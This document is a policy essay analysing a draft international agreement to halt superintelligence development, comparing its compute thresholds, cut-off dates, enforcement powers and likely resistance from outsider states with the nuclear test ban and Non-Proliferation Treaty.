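The fullest draft agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues fear that superintelligence could kill everyone, and they admit that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt their plan.

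The draft's limits are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train an AI model. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than companies have used for many existing models. Any training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² operations in about a week, so even a university in Lyon might need permission from both governments.

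An Executive Council would run the agreement, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. If the two agreed, they could amend the treaty for everyone. Other countries in the treaty could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. They would have less formal power than the ordinary members of the 1963 test ban, who vote on amendments.

Countries that stayed outside would be treated more harshly. Members would deny them advanced AI chips. If there was credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, any member could take "Protective Actions" against it, including sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. In 1963 Kennedy's officials secretly discussed joint American and Soviet strikes on China's nuclear programme. The MIRI draft would write a similar power into the treaty, though it forbids annexation and has the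 Council review each action afterwards.

Other proposals are less detailed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) borrowed principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, another American non-profit, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants a deal between all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with companies in several countries developing AI slowly and openly. Under that plan, some outsider states could still become leading developers.

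### An AI version of the 1967 cut-off

MIRI's limit on training is the same for every country. But if the United States and China wanted to keep developing frontier AI while others stopped, their agreement would have to define who could continue, as the NPT did with its cutoff of 1 January 1967. The clause might read: "A frontier-AI state is one in which a domestic developer trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP before 1 January 2025." The European Union's AI Act already uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose systemic risks, according to the research institute Epoch AI.

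The table applies this clause and some variants to five countries, using Epoch's estimates. The data for 10²³ FLOP runs to August 2026, but the list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP ends in mid-2025.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Trained before | France | Britain | South Korea | UAE | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 1 January 2018 | Out | In | Out | Out | Out |
| 10²³ | 19 August 2026 | In | In | In | In | Out |
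| 10²⁵ | 1 January 2024 | Out | Only if Google DeepMind counts | Out | Out | Out |
| 10²⁵ | 1 January 2025 | In | Only if Google DeepMind counts | Out | Out | Out |
| 10²⁶ | 1 July 2025 | Out | Unclear, even if Google DeepMind counts | Out | Out | Out |

A threshold as low as 10²³ FLOP with a cutoff date in 2018 would have admitted only Britain, not the United States or China. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found that the first two models above that threshold were versions of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London company, published both in 2017. The next, by Google, appeared in 2020.

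Britain's place also depends on what "domestic" means. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, and DeepMind trained every large model that Rahman and colleagues counted as purely British. They count DeepMind's models as multinational from April 2023, when the lab merged with Google's own AI team. If the clause required domestic ownership, Britain would still have had no qualifying model in their 2024 data.

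By August 2026 the threshold of 10²³ FLOP excluded very few countries that had tried to build a large model. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), which uses Epoch's figures, lists nineteen countries and Hong Kong. In May it did not yet list Poland or Ukraine. India is still missing, though Epoch may have overlooked a model. Training at this scale costs only hundreds of thousands of dollars, so India could easily qualify if the cutoff date allowed it.

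With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, moving the cut-off date by a year changes whether France and China qualify. The earliest Chinese model on Epoch AI's list, GLM-4, dates from January 2024, so a cut-off at the start of that year would exclude China, one of the agreement's two sponsors. With a cut-off a year later, France would also qualify through the Paris company Mistral, which used about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its Large model and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for Large 2. Saudi Arabia would qualify through a model from its oil company, Aramco. The UAE's Falcon-180B falls short at 3.8 × 10²⁴.

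Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would exclude France, but on the mid-2025 figures it would also exclude China, whose largest model with an estimate, GLM-4-Plus, used about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To include China and exclude France, the sponsors would have had to set the threshold between 2.1 × 10²⁵ and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That gap is smaller than the likely error in the Chinese figure, which Epoch AI inferred from the model's benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Even the estimates Epoch labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three.

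The sponsors could probably find a clearer gap between themselves and other countries today. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's data to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models.

The NPT's test was much easier to apply than a compute threshold would be, because a country either had or had not set off a nuclear explosion before 1967. The sponsors chose a date eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so nobody could rush to meet it. A compute threshold would also go out of date. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at today's frontier would be 1/125 of the frontier in three years. The sponsors would have to keep raising it, and each time they would again be deciding which countries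 counted.

India is outside in every row of the table, as it was under the NPT's own date.

### What resistance would look like

France and China refused to join the test ban while they built their own weapons. To do the same with AI, a government would reject the agreement and have a national company train a model above the agreed limit. France's Mistral AI could try, but it trained its Large 3 model on 3,000 H200 chips from the American company Nvidia, and the US government could block further sales.

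France could break MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with the 3,000 H200 chips it has, but it would need many more to catch up with the largest training runs. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, which has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. If each chip averaged 40 percent of that, a reasonable assumption for a training run, the 3,000 together would perform about 10²³ operations a day. They would pass MIRI's limit in ten days and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three months. They would need more than thirteen years to match the training run for Grok 4, a model by Elon Musk's company xAI. That run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and is the largest known to Epoch.

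Money would not remove this dependence. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by a Washington think tank, finds that the UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment in national AI projects. The UAE could afford a very large training run, but it would still have to buy the chips abroad. A country that refused to join might gain more from research into better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a treaty stopped this research among its members, a country outside it could be the only one still making progress.

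Any government could make a more radical counter-proposal, most easily one with no frontier AI to lose. In 1963 China answered the test ban by proposing to abolish all nuclear weapons. India or Brazil might answer a limit on new models by demanding that the United States and China shut down their existing models or put them under international control. This demand might find more support than China's did. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely.

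Some AI-safety researchers have proposed that middle powers (influential states below the rank of superpower) write such a ban and start without the United States or China. The agreement would take effect once its members had a fifth of the world's economic output and a fifth of its population. The European Union and India together could probably just meet both conditions. Members would restrict trade in AI products with non-members and jointly raise the penalties as those countries approached superintelligence. The plan's weakness is that members would be threatening the country that supplies their chips, which could retaliate against them one at a time.

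A counter-proposal would be more credible than China's was if its author accepted inspectors in its own data centres first.

France also protested by leaving its seat at Geneva empty, but a country needs a seat to protest that way. Under the MIRI draft, the Council could invite selected members to join its discussions and see sensitive information, but not to vote. If Britain or India declined, it would lose the information without blocking anything, much as France did not block anything in Geneva. Taiwan's absence would do more damage, because its factories make most of the world's AI chips and the agreement depends on tracking new ones. The absence of the Netherlands would too, because ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips there.

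In 1968 France declined to join the NPT but promised to behave as if it had. The MIRI draft suggests a similar arrangement for Taiwan, whose membership Beijing would be unlikely to accept. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan already considers itself bound by the NPT's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. France or India could likewise follow an AI agreement's rules without joining a treaty that ranked them below its sponsors.

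A promise to follow an AI agreement without joining it would probably not be enough this time. France made such a promise about the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and later sold Iraq a reactor that ran on weapons-usable uranium. Under the MIRI draft, a country that kept to the limit but refused to join would still lose its chip supply unless it negotiated an exception. Instead of joining, it might offer to accept inspectors from a third country.

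Supplying others is probably the method best suited to AI. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with enough chips can then run the model without having trained it. Mistral released Large 3 this way, under a licence that lets people use and modify it freely. Nobody can recall a published model, whereas France could halt the delivery of Pakistan's reprocessing plant partway through.

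Publishing weights is also common. In early 2024, people could download the weights of 38 of the 81 large models in Rahman and colleagues' data, and twelve of those were Chinese. China would therefore have to restrict a practice in which its own companies are prominent. The MIRI draft accepts that governments cannot stop people from using models that are already public, and limits only how much further people may train them.

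The few countries that can supply chip-making equipment would have more influence over the agreement than countries with a modest AI model of their own. If the Netherlands or Japan stayed outside and sold freely, other outsiders could eventually make their own chips. This would take years, and both countries have close ties to the United States, so they seem more likely to bargain with their exports than to defy the agreement.

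### Where the comparison breaks down

In 1963 France had the bomb and China was close to building one. Today most countries outside a US–China agreement would have no AI model comparable to the leading American and Chinese ones, and they depend on American chips and often on American models. They are therefore less likely to refuse openly than France and China were in the 1960s. But countries that comply because they have no choice may try to escape their dependence, as de Gaulle did when he refused American missiles.

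A US–China agreement would also weaken the bargaining position of American allies. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, advises countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to bargain with the United States, which needs their help to beat China. The United States would need that help less after an agreement, but it would still need them to comply with the terms, and they could ask for something in return.

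Violations of an AI agreement would be harder to detect than atmospheric nuclear tests, which the sponsors could monitor from outside. Intelligence agencies probably know where the largest data centres are, but Scher and colleagues think inspectors need physical access to the chips to be sure how they are being used. Officials would also have to interview researchers, because a small group could develop better training methods on ordinary hardware. Honest members would therefore have to accept more intrusion than test monitoring required, which would make the charge of superpower rule more plausible.

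Private companies hold most frontier AI, whereas governments owned the nuclear weapons of the 1960s. By Epoch's count, five American companies had about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The American government could not commit those chips to an agreement by signing it alone. Scher and colleagues suggest that it might have to take them through eminent domain and compensate the owners. Outsiders would therefore have some reason to doubt that the United States could carry out the agreement.

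But outsiders have influence over private AI companies that France and China did not have over the American and Soviet arsenals. American AI companies want European and Indian customers, and governments can refuse them access to those markets. The European Union already regulates the models that companies sell in its market. Its members could demand safety information directly from the companies, even if Washington and Beijing gave them no part in the agreement.

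The most troubling difference may be how long the sponsors can wait for outsiders to join. France and China took 24 years to join the NPT, and the treaty survived without them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped advancing their AI without global enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up with today's frontier in perhaps a couple of years. They compare a country outside the agreement creating a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If they are right, the United States and China could not wait for outsiders to change their minds, and would have to offer them better terms early or threaten them. If the danger is smaller or further away, they could be as patient as the NPT's sponsors were with France and China.

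### Which terms might answer the charge

MIRI's researchers prefer to compare their plan to a wartime alliance between rivals, such as the one between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Hitler, rather than mainly to non-proliferation. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that non-proliferation keeps a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands, while their agreement would stop anyone from creating it, including the superpowers. The wartime alliance is not a reassuring example for outsiders. It formed against a real threat, but its leaders still decided matters at Yalta for countries that were not there.

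The limit in the MIRI draft would bind the United States and China themselves. If inspectors could check that both had stopped, outsiders could not say that the sponsors had given up nothing, a charge the NPT's sponsors were less able to answer. The draft would also meet one of the French Foreign Ministry's complaints about the test ban, which was that the ban opened no weapons to inspection.

But the draft would also preserve the sponsors' lead. Companies could keep using most models they had trained before the agreement. Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as the draft would allow for any new model. A French or Indian company could not legally catch up, while American companies would keep most of their existing models. The French ministry's other complaint about the test ban, that it would fix the superpowers' arsenals at their existing level, would apply quite accurately here.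 To answer it, the sponsors would have to retire their largest models or share access to them.

The nuclear cases are only limited evidence that placing duties on the holders would win over a government that refuses to join. France and China joined the NPT in 1992 even though the superpowers had not met either country's demands for disarmament. Such duties would probably do more to satisfy countries like Mexico and Sweden, which accepted the NPT but pressed the nuclear powers to keep their side of the bargain.

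There is mixed evidence that countries accept rules more readily when they help draft them. France gave up its place in the NPT negotiations, and France and China had both finished testing by the time they signed the comprehensive test ban they had helped negotiate. The London talks on nuclear exports are better evidence, because France accepted common guidelines there while it still had exports to lose. An AI agreement could give chip-making countries a similar role, but they might use it to protect their sales.

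Access to benefits was a more effective incentive for China than for France. China joined the IAEA when it wanted foreign reactors, whereas de Gaulle refused American nuclear help that would have made France more dependent. The MIRI draft would encourage countries to join by giving them access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A government that thinks like de Gaulle's would ask who could cut off that access. It would value chips on its own territory or a copy of a model's weights more than an account on an American server, but those would be harder for the sponsors to control.

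India is the best evidence for offering a route to equal status. France and China eventually joined the NPT, which offered them status as nuclear-weapon states, while India, which the treaty permanently excluded from that status, has never joined. Status alone was not enough, since France and China could have had it in 1968, but the lack of any route to it may have helped make India's refusal permanent.

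Under the MIRI draft, the Council could admit other countries that had significant power or particular influence over AI. The existing members would have to agree, so China could block India, and the United States could block any country it chose. If the treaty instead admitted any country that trained a large enough model, it would reward countries for training the models it was meant to prevent. It would be safer to tie seats to a record of accepted inspections, to population, or to a rotation among regions. Washington and Beijing would be unlikely to offer this without pressure, because they would give up control.

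### Whether more drafters would mean a weaker treaty

Scher and colleagues would keep the Council small because they think that the agreement must adapt quickly as AI changes and that each additional government whose consent is needed makes this harder. Under their draft, the head of the technical body could change the compute limits immediately in an emergency. The change could stand for up to thirty days before the Council had to approve it, and a conference of a hundred countries could hardly decide that quickly.

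The nuclear record gives this argument considerable support. Three governments settled the 1963 test ban in ten days, while a much larger group spent more than two and a half years negotiating the comprehensive ban, which is still not in force.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was negotiated quickly, but it left out France and China, the two countries that most needed to be in it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, partly because 44 named countries must ratify it first. Its negotiators could have consulted just as widely and still set an easier condition for entry into force.

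The NPT was a compromise between these approaches. The two superpowers wrote the core articles and then accepted changes that other countries wanted. The treaty survived five months of this bargaining. Washington and Beijing could do something similar by agreeing on the training limit first and then negotiating access, inspections and Council seats with everyone else before the text was final. This probably would not satisfy every outsider, since France and China still refused the NPT after those changes.
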